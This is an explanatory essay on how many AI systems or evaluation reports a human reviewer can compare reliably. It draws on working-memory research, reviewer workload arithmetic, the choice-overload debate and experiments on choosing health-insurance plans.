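# How many AI systems or evaluation reports can a human reviewer compare reliably?

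## What a reviewer has to do, and what limits it

Governments, companies and research groups rely on people to check AI systems. A hospital compares several models before buying one, a safety institute tests a model before release, and an auditor reads a developer's account of the risks from its own product. These reviewers rate, rank, select or audit AI systems, their outputs or reports about them. Some of this work has a legal basis in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that such rules assume reviewers still have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve. Most of the evidence on how much capacity one person has comes from outside AI.

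In a modest comparison, an organisation might choose between six AI systems using twelve criteria, such as accuracy on its own documents, refusal of harmful requests, privacy terms and cost. Rating every system on every criterion takes 6 × 12 = 72 judgements. Each extra system adds twelve judgements, and each extra criterion adds six. To choose a system, the reviewer also has to decide how much each criterion counts, such as privacy against cost, and apply those weights to all six systems.

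### Five review tasks

All 72 judgements in the grid are ratings. In each, the reviewer scores one system on one criterion against a standard, which may be a written scale or only a remembered impression of what is good.

Comparing a pair removes the need for that standard. The reviewer only has to say which of two systems is better, but must keep both in mind while deciding. Ranking a set requires a complete order, so the judgements also have to be consistent. A reviewer who puts A above B and B above C can't put C above A. Six systems form fifteen pairs and can be ranked in 720 orders. Picking one system from a set is easier than ranking them all, because the order of the lower places doesn't matter and the reviewer can reject clearly unsuitable candidates early, then spend the remaining time on two or three.

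Auditing a report's argument is a different task, and even a single report can overload a reviewer. Suppose a developer argues that its model poses little risk because the model failed a set of dangerous tasks. The reviewer has to ask whether the tasks capture the danger, whether the developer tried hard enough to make the model succeed, whether it tested the version it released, and whether the conclusion follows if all of that holds. A weak answer to any of these questions changes how much weight the other answers deserve.

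Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory and attention at a given moment. Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information while thinking. The idea comes from research on teaching, and *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* describes two sources of load that add up, intrinsic and extraneous. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself and, according to *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, depends on how many elements a person must process at the same time and how much they interact. A reviewer can take twelve separate ratings one by one because they interact very little, whereas the steps of a safety argument interact a great deal.

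Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented. If six developers report the same test under different settings, the reviewer has to convert the results before comparing them, and that effort contributes nothing to the judgement. Better documents can reduce extraneous load, but intrinsic load falls only if the material gets simpler or the reviewer knows more. *Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation?* describes overload as the two loads together exceeding what working memory can hold, which harms performance.

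### Seven, four, and what the numbers count

The best-known figure for the mind's capacity, seven, comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which applied it to two separate abilities.

Absolute judgement is the ability to identify the size of a single stimulus with nothing beside it for comparison. In one experiment that Miller reviewed, listeners heard tones of different pitch, one at a time, and gave the number assigned to each. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. However many tones there were, listeners could sort them into only about six classes without error. In other experiments, people could distinguish about five classes of loudness, about four of saltiness, and between ten and fifteen positions of a pointer on a line. The average across all the measurements was about 6.5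 classes.

The other ability is memory span, the number of items a person can repeat immediately after hearing them. This is also about seven, but the limit is on the number of items, almost regardless of how much information each contains, whereas absolute judgement is limited by the total amount of information. People can normally repeat about nine binary digits, but one experimenter, Sidney Smith, reached about forty by training himself to regroup the digits into larger units, which Miller called chunks. Miller called it a fundamental mistake to believe that one process explains both limits, and suspected that the match was a coincidence.

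Absolute judgement has some bearing on rating. If the result for tones carries over to AI systems, a reviewer who scores "helpfulness" out of 100 is in effect using between four and ten grades. It may well not carry over, since the experiments used simple sensory qualities. But even in those experiments, a finer scale didn't help. Observers who could give the pointer's position as any number from 0 to 100 did no better than observers who chose from the positions actually in use.

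Adding attributes helps more, though people then judge each one less accurately. Miller measured capacity in bits, where each additional bit doubles the number of equally likely alternatives that a person can tell apart. Listeners managed 2.5 bits for pitch alone and 2.3 for loudness alone, but only 3.1 for both together, less than the sum of 4.8. With six attributes, they could distinguish about 150 kinds of tone. A reviewer who scores all twelve criteria in one reading might therefore get a broad picture but less accurate scores than from a separate reading for each criterion.

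Miller named three ways around the limit on absolute judgement, and review procedures already use all of them. Pairwise comparison makes the judgement relative, a list of criteria adds dimensions, and a checklist splits one large judgement into several made in a row.

*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) put the limit on memory lower, at three to five chunks and about four on average. Cowan defined a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with the other chunks in use. The twelve letters "fbicbsibmirs", for example, form four chunks for someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. On his account, people reach seven when they can rehearse or group the items, so the higher figure reflects these strategies as well as memory capacity. Expertise should therefore help reviewers, because a specialist who recognises five test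 results as one familiar pattern has less to remember than a newcomer who sees them separately.

Psychologists still dispute how many items working memory can hold. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared a task that researchers cite for a limit of four with one that they cite for a limit of seven. With brief displays in the first task, the two estimates differed by about one unit. They attribute the difference to a unit of attention that goes to the procedure a person is carrying out, which the lower estimate leaves out. Capacity also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of around eight for digits, close to six for concrete words, four to five for colours, and only one to two for shaded cubes.

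An organisation cannot work out from these figures how many AI systems a person can review. Cowan's limit of four appears when the experimenter prevents grouping and rehearsal. He excluded tasks in which the display stays visible during recall, because people can then empty the memory store and refill it. A reviewer at a desk works under those excluded conditions, because the documents stay open, a table holds the scores, and the reviewer fills in the 72-cell grid one cell at a time. With notes, tables and sequential work, the reviewer has to keep only the current step in mind.

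Structure helps people even when they have no notes. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) showed participants up to twelve items in sets of different kinds and asked them to recall every set. When pauses separated the sets, participants recalled 2.77 more items from the other sets for each item they lost from the first, as if a group of three took up one place in memory. Without pauses, the gain fell to 1.44. When the experimenters scrambled the order of the items, it fell to about one, so grouping no longer helped. This result supports finishing one system, or one criterion, before starting the next, although recalling coloured shapes for a few seconds is very different from reading evaluation reports.

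Working memory limits still predict a particular kind of mistake. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019), participants made more errors as word lists grew longer, mostly by confusing the right word with another from the same list. They very rarely produced a word that wasn't on the list. A reviewer making the equivalent mistake would remember a test result correctly but credit it to the wrong system. A table with a labelled row for each system guards against this, but it helps less in an audit, where the reviewer has to keep several dependent steps of an argument in mind to see whether they support each other.

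### When the hours run out

A reviewer with perfect notes can still have too much to read. Workload is the number of items multiplied by the time that each one needs at the required depth:

W = V × L

The total review time is W = V × L, where V is the number of items and L is the reviewer's time per item. Naito argues that real review is possible only while W ≤ C, where C is the reviewer time available in the same period.

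Suppose each judgement in the grid takes 25 minutes and the reviewer has 35 hours. Judging one system on twelve criteria takes five hours, so the reviewer can judge six systems in 30 hours and finish in time. Fairly small changes to these numbers would push the total past 35 hours.

| Systems (V) | Criteria | Hours per system (L) | Total hours (W) | Share of the work that 35 hours covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
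| 6 | 12 | 5.0 | 30.0 | all |
| 8 | 12 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 88% |
| 6 | 15 | 6.25 | 37.5 | 93% |
| 7 | 13 | 5.4 | 37.9 | 92% |

Adding two systems, three criteria, or one of each would push the total past the limit. An organisation that counts only the systems can therefore exceed the limit without noticing.

L also covers more than reading. Naito divides it into triage (working out what kind of statement a passage makes, and so which standard applies), judging the content, and responding, such as by writing a reasoned rejection. A tool that speeds up reading may not make responding any faster.

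Once W exceeds C, the reviewer either skips some items or examines each one less thoroughly. Patent offices provide some evidence of what happens in the second case. Naito reports that when a promotion leaves examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

The damage can be hard to see from inside an institution. If 5% of 100 outputs contain an error and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the reviewer catches four and misses one. If the number of outputs then doubles, the reviewer's hours stay fixed, and the catch rate drops to 60%, the reviewer catches six errors and misses four. The number of caught errors has risen by half, which looks like an improvement, but the number of missed errors has quadrupled. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is the one Naito describes, in which institutions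 respond to the errors they observe.

Growth makes the squeeze worse because the two factors multiply. If the number of systems rises by 20% a year and each takes 10% longer to review, the workload rises by 32%. The 30-hour job becomes 39.6 hours after one year. With capacity fixed, the time until workload passes it is

t* = ln(C/W) / ln(1 + g)

where g is the yearly growth rate of the workload and C and W are the starting values. For 35 hours, 30 hours and 32% growth, that gives less than seven months. Extra staff buy less time than one might hope: at 30% growth, doubling capacity postpones the crossing by 2.6 years.

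Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the growth argument concerns fields in which anyone may submit, such as patents and academic papers. A buyer who draws up a shortlist of six controls V and can stop there, unlike an office that must examine every system it receives. The comparison of hours needed with hours available applies to both.

Workload and cognitive load can also change independently. In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Gəruslu (2026) similarly distinguishes the effort software engineers spend checking and repairing what AI tools produce from the mental strain of sifting through many plausible suggestions. The evidence is thin, since it comes from eight sources, seven of them blogs and similar pieces by practitioners. But the distinction is useful in practice, because more hours ease a heavy workload but may do little for a reviewer who has lost track of an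 argument.

### Satisfaction, agreement and accuracy

Reviewing six systems "well" could mean three things. The reviewer may be satisfied with the choice and confident in it. Independent reviewers of the same systems may reach the same judgement. Or the judgement may be correct, meaning it matches a known answer or, if there is none, a stated standard.

Reviewers can be confident and agree with each other but still be wrong. For example, two reviewers may both trust a system because its answers are fluent, and overlook its errors. Disagreement doesn't always mean that one of them made a mistake, since two careful reviewers can interpret the evidence the same way and choose different systems because one gives more weight to privacy and the other to cost.

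Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose two reviewers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is a² + (1 − a)². This gives 68% agreement whether each reviewer is right 80% of the time or wrong 80% of the time. If the reviewers share a bias, their errors are no longer independent, and agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. To find out whether the reviewers are right, someone has to check their judgements against something other than each other's.

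Research on reviewing rarely measures accuracy, agreement and workload together. Experiments on choice overload, the claim that more options leave people worse off, often record satisfaction or whether people choose at all. Studies of conference peer review and of people rating language-model answers rely mainly on agreement between reviewers, since a paper or an answer seldom has one correct score. Researchers can measure accuracy directly in choice tasks with a right answer and in breast screening, where later tests show whether a reader missed a cancer. Reviews of developers' safety documents have no answer key and mainly provide evidence about workload, such as how much there was to read, how many people read it, and how long they had.

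## Jam, chocolates and the dispute over choice overload

In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported three experiments in *When Choice Is Demotivating*. People offered many options bought less, wrote weaker essays or were less happy with what they picked than people offered only a few. These results challenged the standard economic assumption that an extra option does no harm because people can ignore it. If reviewers react the same way, adding candidates to a shortlist could make a review worse. Other researchers have since disputed how often the effect occurs and what causes it.

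### The three experiments

Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table of exotic jams at the entrance to an upscale grocery shop. The table held six jams on some days and 24 on others, and every shopper who approached received a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller display. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) gives the sample size as 249 shoppers.

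The two displays may have attracted different kinds of people, for instance if the larger one drew more shoppers who were only curious. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, therefore prefer to compare the share of all shoppers who bought a jam, whether or not they stopped at the table. That share was 2% with the larger display and 12% with the smaller one, a gap that is still large but smaller than the one among shoppers who stopped.

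In another of the experiments, people who chose an essay topic from a longer list wrote worse essays on average. This comes closer than the jam stall to measuring performance, but a weak essay doesn't show that its writer chose the wrong topic.

In the chocolate experiment, 67 participants chose from either six or 30 exotic chocolates. Those who saw 30 enjoyed choosing more, although they found it more difficult and frustrating. They were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked, rating it 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 in the other group. Participants could then take a box of chocolates instead of money as payment. Of those who had chosen from 30, 12% took the box, compared with 48% of those who had chosen from six. Similarly, a reviewer who likes having many candidates to look through may be less happy with the final decision.

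Adding options could plausibly help or hinder people's choices. As a set grows, the best options become more alike and there is more information to take in. The runner-up also gets more attractive, so people may regret passing it over. But a larger set is more likely to contain something suitable, and it gives people a better idea of how good the options are in general.

### An average near zero

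Several attempts to repeat the original results failed. Scheibehenne reran the jam study in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people, about twice the original sample, and found almost no effect. Greifeneder found no difference between small and large sets of exotic chocolates, and a version with jelly beans also failed to reproduce the effect. The researchers noted small differences from the original procedures, but if those can remove the effect, it isn't very robust.

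Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd then pooled the results of 63 conditions from 50 experiments in a meta-analysis. The 5,036 participants chose among things such as wine, mobile phones, holidays and charities. The small sets had seven options on average and the large ones 34. To compare the results, the researchers converted each one to Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A positive d meant that people did worse with the larger set, and a negative d meant that they did better.

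The mean effect was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. The results varied too much for chance to be a likely explanation, so a mean near zero doesn't imply that the number of options never matters. The true effects had an estimated variance of 0.12, or a standard deviation of about 0.35. If they are normally distributed, as in the model, about 95% of them lie between −0.66 and 0.70. Around 30% of settings would then produce overload of at least 0.2, which researchers usually call a small effect, and about 26% would produce a benefit of at least that size.

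These shares may be too high. When Scheibehenne and colleagues removed the six highest and six lowest results, the mean stayed at zero, but the proportion of variation they attributed to real differences between studies fell from 68% to 22%. A few experiments with extreme results in both directions account for most of the spread. Published experiments showed more overload than unpublished ones, by 0.27 on the same scale after adjusting for other features of the studies, and older experiments showed more than recent ones.

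The number of options in the large set didn't predict the effect, which is the most awkward finding for anyone hoping to limit the size of a shortlist. A curve that allowed for more options helping up to a point and then hurting explained only 2% of the variation.

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) analyzed 99 observations covering 7,202 people in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* and reached a different conclusion. They found four conditions that reliably changed the effect of set size, and a significant overall effect after accounting for them. They had already criticized the earlier meta-analysis in 2010, in the same journal issue that published it, and Scheibehenne and colleagues answered in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*.

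Both sets of results can be correct. Suppose researchers run ten experiments, five with a deadline and five without. If the effect is 0.3 in each experiment with a deadline and −0.3 in each one without, the average is zero, although the deadline makes a large and consistent difference. If eight had a deadline and two did not, the average would be 0.18. The average therefore depends partly on which experiments researchers choose to run. An adjusted estimate like the one in Chernev and colleagues instead describes the effect under particular conditions.

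The teams also agree on more than their main results suggest. Scheibehenne and colleagues found that people with expertise or clear prior preferences did better with more options, by half a standard deviation relative to other people. But they couldn't find a set of conditions that reliably produces overload. For example, one experiment in their review found overload only when the options weren't sorted into categories, but most of the studies that found no overload hadn't sorted their options either.

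Later meta-analyses have reached conflicting conclusions about choice overload. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, cite a 2018 meta-analysis that found strong evidence for the effect and a 2014 one that found a general lack of support.

### Four conditions that matter

Chernev and colleagues identified four moderators, which are conditions that change the size or direction of an effect: the complexity of the set of options, the difficulty of the task, uncertainty about preferences and the goal of the decision. The experiments studied consumers, so applying these moderators to people who choose AI systems is an inference.

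A set is complex when its options are hard to compare, for instance because each has many attributes or none is clearly best. In an experiment by Greifeneder and colleagues, people chose from six or 30 pencils. The larger set caused no overload when the descriptions covered one attribute (d = −0.12), but strong overload when they covered six (d = 0.81). Choices between MP3 players followed the same pattern, with d = −0.28 for four attributes and d = 0.54 for nine.

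By this reasoning, a reviewer who compares six AI systems on twelve criteria is more at risk of choice overload than one who compares the same six on price and speed. If one system is best on every criterion, the decision is easy however many systems there are. Screening the systems against a few essential requirements before the full comparison should help, because it cuts the number of options while the descriptions are still short.

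Task difficulty includes features of the decision itself, such as a time limit. Inbar and colleagues offered people six or 30 chocolates, and found severe overload among those they rushed (d = 1.21) and almost none among the others (d = 0.08). With only 21 participants at each pace, the exact figures are unreliable, but an experiment by Haynes also found overload only under time pressure. So a reviewer who can comfortably compare a set of systems over two weeks may struggle to compare the same set in two days, even if that is just enough time to read everything. In another experiment, people struggled with large sets when they knew they would have to justify their choice. That could affect auditors and procurement staff, who usually have to give written reasons.

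Uncertainty about preferences means people don't yet know what they want, or how to weigh one quality against another. In one of Chernev's earlier experiments, people chose from four or 16 chocolates. Those without a clear idea of their ideal chocolate did worse with 16 (d = 0.72), while those with a clear idea did better (d = −0.36). Iyengar and Lepper had used exotic products so that people couldn't rely on existing favourites.

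A hospital that hasn't decided how much accuracy it would give up for better privacy is like the first group. It could decide how much weight to give each before anyone opens the developers' documents. An experienced reviewer may already have firm priorities, and might then benefit from a longer list.

The effect of the decision's goal is less clear. Chernev and colleagues found more overload when people mainly wanted to minimise effort. Zhang and Xu distinguish people who intend to buy from people who are only browsing, and expect the number of options to matter less to browsers, who have less to gain and feel less pressure. But Dean and colleagues give a lack of commitment to buying as an example of something that increases overload. For AI review, the clearest inference is that reviewers who want to finish a selection quickly are more at risk. It is uncertain whether reviewers who are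 only surveying the market are at less risk.

### Why two set sizes are too few

Satisfaction follows an inverted U if adding options raises it at first and later lowers it. Nearly all the experiments compared only two set sizes. Comparing six options with 24 can show that satisfaction was higher with six, but not whether it peaked at six, at twelve or somewhere else.

Zhang and Xu describe the curve as a benefit that grows with the number of options minus a cost that eventually grows faster. In simplified notation, satisfaction with n options is

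S(n) = b·n^α − c·n^γ

where b and c set the size of the benefit and the cost, and the exponents α and γ set how quickly each one grows, with γ larger than α. For positive exponents, the peak is at

n* = (αb / γc)^(1/(γ − α))

Suppose that the benefit of n options is 6√n, so each extra option adds less than the one before, and that every option requires the same effort, c. Some evidence supports the diminishing benefit. The Academy of Marketing Science's *What Drives Perceived Variety* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Victor Mejía, which found that each added item contributes less to how varied a range seems. The table applies this invented example to an experiment that compares six options with 24.

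| Cost per option (c) | Best number of options | Satisfaction with 6 | Satisfaction with 24 | What the experiment would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9 | 8.7 | 5.4 | overload |
| 0.82 | about 13 | 9.8 | 9.7 | almost no difference |
| 0.50 | 36 | 11.7 | 17.4 | more options are better |

Satisfaction eventually falls in all three cases, but only one of the experiments would detect the fall. A moderator that changes the effort per option also changes the number of options at which satisfaction peaks. Here, halving the effort raises that number from nine to 36, though the fourfold increase depends on the example's exponents. If reviewers have a similar curve, they could benefit from a longer shortlist when the documents are easier to compare.

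Zhang and Xu looked for signs of such a curve in the existing two-size experiments. They ordered the experiments by the midpoint between their two set sizes, then measured how much the results varied among neighbouring studies. They reasoned that if satisfaction only rises or only falls with set size, variation can't be greatest in the middle of the order. If satisfaction peaks at a fixed point and moderators make the curve steeper or flatter, results should vary most at the two ends. But if the peak moves from one setting to another, studies near it can get opposite results, so variation should be greatest in the middle. Zhang and Xu found the most variation in the middle, and concluded that choice overload exists and that moderators shift the point at which it begins.

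A moving peak would also explain why the curve in the 2010 meta-analysis fitted so badly, since pooling experiments with different peaks hides any curve each might have. But the evidence is indirect because it comes from experiments that weren't designed to find a curve. A few studies did test more set sizes. Shah and Wolford offered between two and 20 pens in steps of two, and Reutskaja and Hogarth offered between five and 30 gift boxes in steps of five. Both sets of results suggested that extra options help up to a point and then hurt, but they don't show where the peak would be for AI systems.

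Comparing only two assortment sizes also makes overload hard to detect, according to Dean and colleagues. They study one form of overload, in which people stick with a default, such as buying nothing, more often when they have more options. Suppose 12% of shoppers buy a jam when there are six. If tastes for different jams are independent, each jam appeals to about 2% of shoppers, and about 38% should find one they like among 24. If only 20% then bought one, the usual comparison would show sales rising from 12% to 20% and miss the overload, although about half of the expected buyers had bought nothing.

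Their own experiment used twelve options, each a sum of numbers written out in words, plus a guaranteed default of $3.50. The 1,832 participants made ten choices each. One choice included all twelve options, and the others offered only one or two alternatives to the default. On average, people kept the default less often when they had all twelve, so the usual comparison would have shown no sign of choice overload.

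Dean and colleagues instead tested whether people kept the default more often with the full set than with at least one of the 78 smaller sets. Adding options should never make the default more popular. They still found overload after correcting for the chance that one of so many comparisons would fail by luck. Even with only two alternatives, people kept the default more often than they should have, given their choices with one. Overload might therefore begin with very small sets when each option takes effort to evaluate.

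The equivalent default for an organisation would be to keep its present AI system or postpone the decision. The comparison has limits, because people may defer less when the default is plainly bad. Aguiar and colleagues (2023) tested every possible subset of six lotteries and reported no overload. Dean and colleagues think this may be because the default was obviously worse than the alternatives.

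### Satisfaction, sales and correct choices

Most of these experiments measured satisfaction and whether people chose anything, and both measures are hard to interpret. Participants who rate their satisfaction may be thinking of the option they picked, the process of choosing or the whole experience, and the chocolate study shows that these can differ. People who choose nothing may be overwhelmed, but they may also prefer what they already have or be sensibly waiting for something better.

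Research on online shopping also has commercial aims. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Long and colleagues (2024), who studied choice overload in online recommender systems, advise retailers to test how many recommendations bring in the most profit. That number may not be the one that helps customers choose best.

Chernev and colleagues found that satisfaction or confidence, regret, deferral and switching to another option were interchangeable measures of overload. None of the four measures whether a person chose correctly. Jam is a matter of taste, with no right answer, but an AI system can fail at the work an organisation bought it to do. Experiments need to score accuracy to show whether extra options lead to more mistakes.

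## Does accuracy fall with more options? Experiments with a right answer

Researchers can score how accurately people choose health insurance. Once they fix how much care an imaginary patient will need, each plan has a definite yearly cost, and one plan is the cheapest. Many of the experiments imitate Medicare Part D, the American programme through which older people buy prescription drug cover from private insurers. People usually made more mistakes when they had more plans to choose from, but the effort needed to evaluate each plan seems to matter at least as much as the number of plans.

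### Finding the cheapest plan

In *How Much Choice Is Too Much?* (2009), Hanoch, Rice and colleagues gave 192 adults in Claremont, California, a list of 3, 10 or 20 made-up drug plans and asked four factual questions about it. People with longer lists did worse. Half of the participants were 65 or older, and HealthDay's *Data Overload May Complicate Insurance Choices* (2009) reported that they were 59% less likely than the younger participants to identify the right plan.

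In *Aging and choice*, Tanius, Wood and colleagues (2009) asked people to pick one drug plan from six or 24. A table listed only each plan's monthly premium, average monthly payment towards drugs and distance to a pharmacy, and participants had no time limit. The researchers gave three points for picking the best plan, one for the worst and two for any other. The average score was 2.89 with six plans and 2.76 with 24. Nobody picked the worst plan, so about 89% found the best of six and 76% found the best of 24. Skill with numbers predicted success more strongly than the number of plans did.

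Some of those mistakes may have reflected preferences. The best of the 24 plans costs $53 a month in total and has a pharmacy "close" by. Another costs $65 and has one "very close", and someone who has trouble walking might sensibly pay the extra $12. The experiment also may not be independent of the one by Hanoch and colleagues. Both had 192 participants, half of them 65 or older, and they shared three researchers and a test site, so the two papers may describe the same people.

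People with medical training also choose less accurately when they have more options. Barnes, Hanoch and colleagues (2013), in *Physician Trainees’ Decision Making and Information Processing*, tested 70 medical students and junior doctors, who averaged 10.4 out of 11 on a numeracy test. Each helped an imaginary friend choose once from three plans and once from nine. A table gave the estimated annual cost of every plan, so they didn't need to calculate anything. They picked the cheapest plan 67.3% of the time with three plans and 32.8% with nine. On average, their choices cost $60 a year more than the cheapest plan when there were three plans and $129 more when there were nine.

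Those percentages mean that the odds of a correct choice were about 4.2 times as high with three plans. Barnes and colleagues estimated a ratio of 10.75 after adjusting for numeracy, training and search strategy, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 49. In *Choosing the Right Medicare Prescription Drug Plan*, a study of 150 people, the odds of success were four times as high with three plans as with nine, which is close to the unadjusted ratio.

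Two features of the task may have made the trainees look worse than they were. The software hid every figure except the one under the mouse pointer, whereas a reviewer with a spreadsheet can see them all. Bill wanted a low annual cost, but he also asked for a low premium, a low deductible and a company he could trust. A trainee who accepted a slightly higher annual cost for a well-known company arguably did what Bill wanted, but the researchers counted the choice as wrong.

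### Allowing for lucky guesses

In most American health insurance, finding the cheapest plan takes some arithmetic. The buyer pays a monthly premium, a copayment for each visit to a doctor, and other bills up to a limit called the deductible. Johnson, Hassin and colleagues (2013), in *Can Consumers Make Affordable Care Affordable?*, used this formula:

annual cost = 12 × premium + visits × copayment + the smaller of the deductible and the other bills

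Suppose a family expects nine visits and $900 of other bills in a year. Plan A has a $300 monthly premium, a $20 copayment and a $500 deductible, so it costs $3,600 + $180 + $500 = $4,280. Plan B has a $240 monthly premium, a $40 copayment and a $1,000 deductible, so it costs $2,880 + $360 + $900 = $4,140. Plan B is $140 cheaper, even though its copayment and deductible are higher.

Johnson and colleagues ran six online experiments in which every participant chose a health insurance plan once from four options and once from eight. Participants first had to pass a test on the insurance terms, and the researchers told them how much medical care to expect. In the first experiment, 42% found the cheapest of four plans and 21% found the cheapest of eight, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from random choice.

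Longer menus reduce accuracy even when everyone guesses, since a random choice is right 25% of the time with four plans and 12.5% with eight. A simple correction assumes that a proportion k of people know the answer and the rest guess blindly. With n options, the proportion of correct choices is then

p = k + (1 − k)/n, which gives k = (np − 1)/(n − 1)

The table applies this correction to three of the experiments.

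| Experiment | Plans | Correct | Correct by pure guessing | Corrected for guessing (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | 3 | 67% | 33% | 51% |
| Barnes and colleagues | 9 | 33% | 11% | 24% |
| Johnson and colleagues, first experiment | 4 | 42% | 25% | 23% |
| Johnson and colleagues, first experiment | 8 | 21% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Tanius and colleagues | 6 | 89% | 17% | 87% |
| Tanius and colleagues | 24 | 76% | 4% | 75% |

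Accuracy still falls with more options in all three experiments, but it varies more between the experiments than within them. People did much better with 24 plans in a simple table than with four plans that each needed several steps of arithmetic. The comparison is rough because the participants and tasks also differed in other ways, but it suggests that an organisation could gain more by making each option easier to assess than by removing a few.

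The correction doesn't remove every effect of guessing. Tanius and colleagues point out that people might rule out a fixed proportion of the plans and then guess among the rest. Someone who correctly ruled out two-thirds would have two plans left out of six, but eight out of 24, so their chance of guessing correctly would fall from 50% to 12.5% even though their judgement was just as good. Tanius and colleagues add that the same process would still lead to worse choices from long menus in real life.

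The percentage of correct choices also counts picking the second-best option as a failure. Suppose the quality of AI systems is spread evenly and at random between 0 and 100. The best of three then scores 75 on average, while the second best of nine scores 80. A reviewer who always picks the second best of nine would therefore get a better system, on average, than one who always picks the best of three. The experiments compare each choice only with the best plan on the same menu, so they don't measure this advantage of a longer list.

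Real purchases are harder to interpret than these experiments because buyers may have reasons to pay more, such as trust in a particular insurer. Barnes and colleagues cite an analysis of Medicare claims in which only 5.2% of people had the cheapest plan available to them. Chicago Policy Review's *Medicare Part D Plans* (2015) describes a study by Ketcham, Lucarelli and Powers that found little evidence of choice overload among real Medicare buyers, many of whom responded to changes in price. The review attributes this to people's strong preferences about healthcare, which would fit the consumer experiments in which clear preferences protected people from overload.

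### A calculator, a lesson and a default

Johnson and colleagues also tested ways to help people choose. In the second experiment, each correct choice earned $1 and an entry in a $200 lottery, but accuracy stayed close to chance. People who spent longer on the task did no better.

The third and fourth experiments gave some participants a calculator that showed each plan's total annual cost. It made no clear difference in the third experiment. In the fourth, it raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, to only 47%, and cut the average overpayment by $216, to $364. Many people apparently didn't accept that they should minimise the total. They chose as if a dollar of deductibles or other out-of-pocket costs mattered more than a dollar of premium.

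MBA students on a consumer finance course did far better at the same task without a calculator. They found the cheapest plan 73% of the time and overpaid by $126 on average. The 40% who said they had used Excel found it 85% of the time and overpaid by $47 on average. These students chose to use a spreadsheet, so they may have been the more careful ones. Still, the result suggests that people need both to understand what to calculate and to have a tool that does the arithmetic.

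In the sixth experiment, everyone took a short lesson on annual cost and had to answer a quiz question correctly. People who received only the lesson chose about as well as participants in the earlier experiments, and overpaid by $533 on average. Stronger financial incentives made people spend 38% longer on their decisions without making them significantly more accurate. Adding a calculator improved choices, and so did adding a "smart default", which preselected the cheapest plan but let people change it. People who had both tools overpaid by only $77 and did about as well as the MBA students. Because everyone took the lesson, the experiment can't show whether the tools would have worked as well without it.

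Other experiments also support giving people a recommendation or a single total. In *Can Plan Recommendations Improve the Coverage Decisions of Vulnerable Populations*, 42% of people without a recommendation chose the best plan in the first year and 32% in the second. Recommendations raised the chance of choosing the cheapest plan by 21 percentage points, and those from doctors and from the government both worked. *Why do few Medicare beneficiaries switch their Part D prescription drug plans?* describes three randomised experiments in which people chose cheaper plans when they saw one personalised annual cost instead of separate premiums, deductibles and copayments.

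Defaults and recommendations are risky because someone else has to know the right answer first. In the sixth experiment, the default was the cheapest plan, so the 21% of people who rejected it all moved to a worse one. Johnson and colleagues never made a bad plan the default, so their results don't show how many people would have noticed. A consultant's recommended AI system works like a default, and a reviewer who accepts it without checking will choose well only if the consultant did.

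People also had little idea how well they were doing. Participants without help rated their confidence between 6.6 and 7.6 on a nine-point scale, and confidence had almost no relationship with accuracy (a correlation of 0.09). The incentives in the sixth experiment made people more confident but no more accurate. Reviewers who need help may therefore not realise it, so an organisation shouldn't wait for them to ask.

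### From weighing to eliminating

Having more options can also change how people decide. John Payne studied this in *Task Complexity and Contingent Processing in Decision Making* (1976) by tracing which information people looked at as they chose an apartment. With two apartments, they tended to look at all the attributes and let a strength in one make up for a weakness in another. With more apartments, they first eliminated some on one or two attributes and compared only the rest in detail.

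Barnes and colleagues saw a related shift in their mouse records. They scored each search from −1 (always moving between attributes of the same plan) to 1 (always comparing different plans on the same attribute). The average was −0.19 with three plans and 0.16 with nine. Comparing plans on one attribute was the efficient way to find the lowest annual cost, yet the trainees did worse with nine plans. After adjusting for search pattern, they still found a large effect of menu size, so the change in strategy doesn't seem to explain the extra mistakes.

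Elimination saves time, but it can remove the best option. Suppose an organisation compares four AI systems and gives accuracy 50% of the weight, privacy 30% and cost 20%. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher cost score means a cheaper system.

| System | Accuracy (50%) | Privacy (30%) | Cost (20%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7.7 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6.6 |
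| D | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6.7 |

A is the best system by these weights. A reviewer in a hurry might first reject every system that scores below 5 on cost, which removes A, and then pick D, the most accurate of the other three. D is only third best overall. The reviewer reads seven scores instead of twelve, but doesn't see that A's accuracy and privacy make up for its price.

Eliminating A would be right if the organisation couldn't afford it. The budget would then be a requirement, and greater accuracy couldn't make up for exceeding it. The mistake is treating a preference as a requirement, and it does the most harm when the reviewer starts with a criterion that has little weight.

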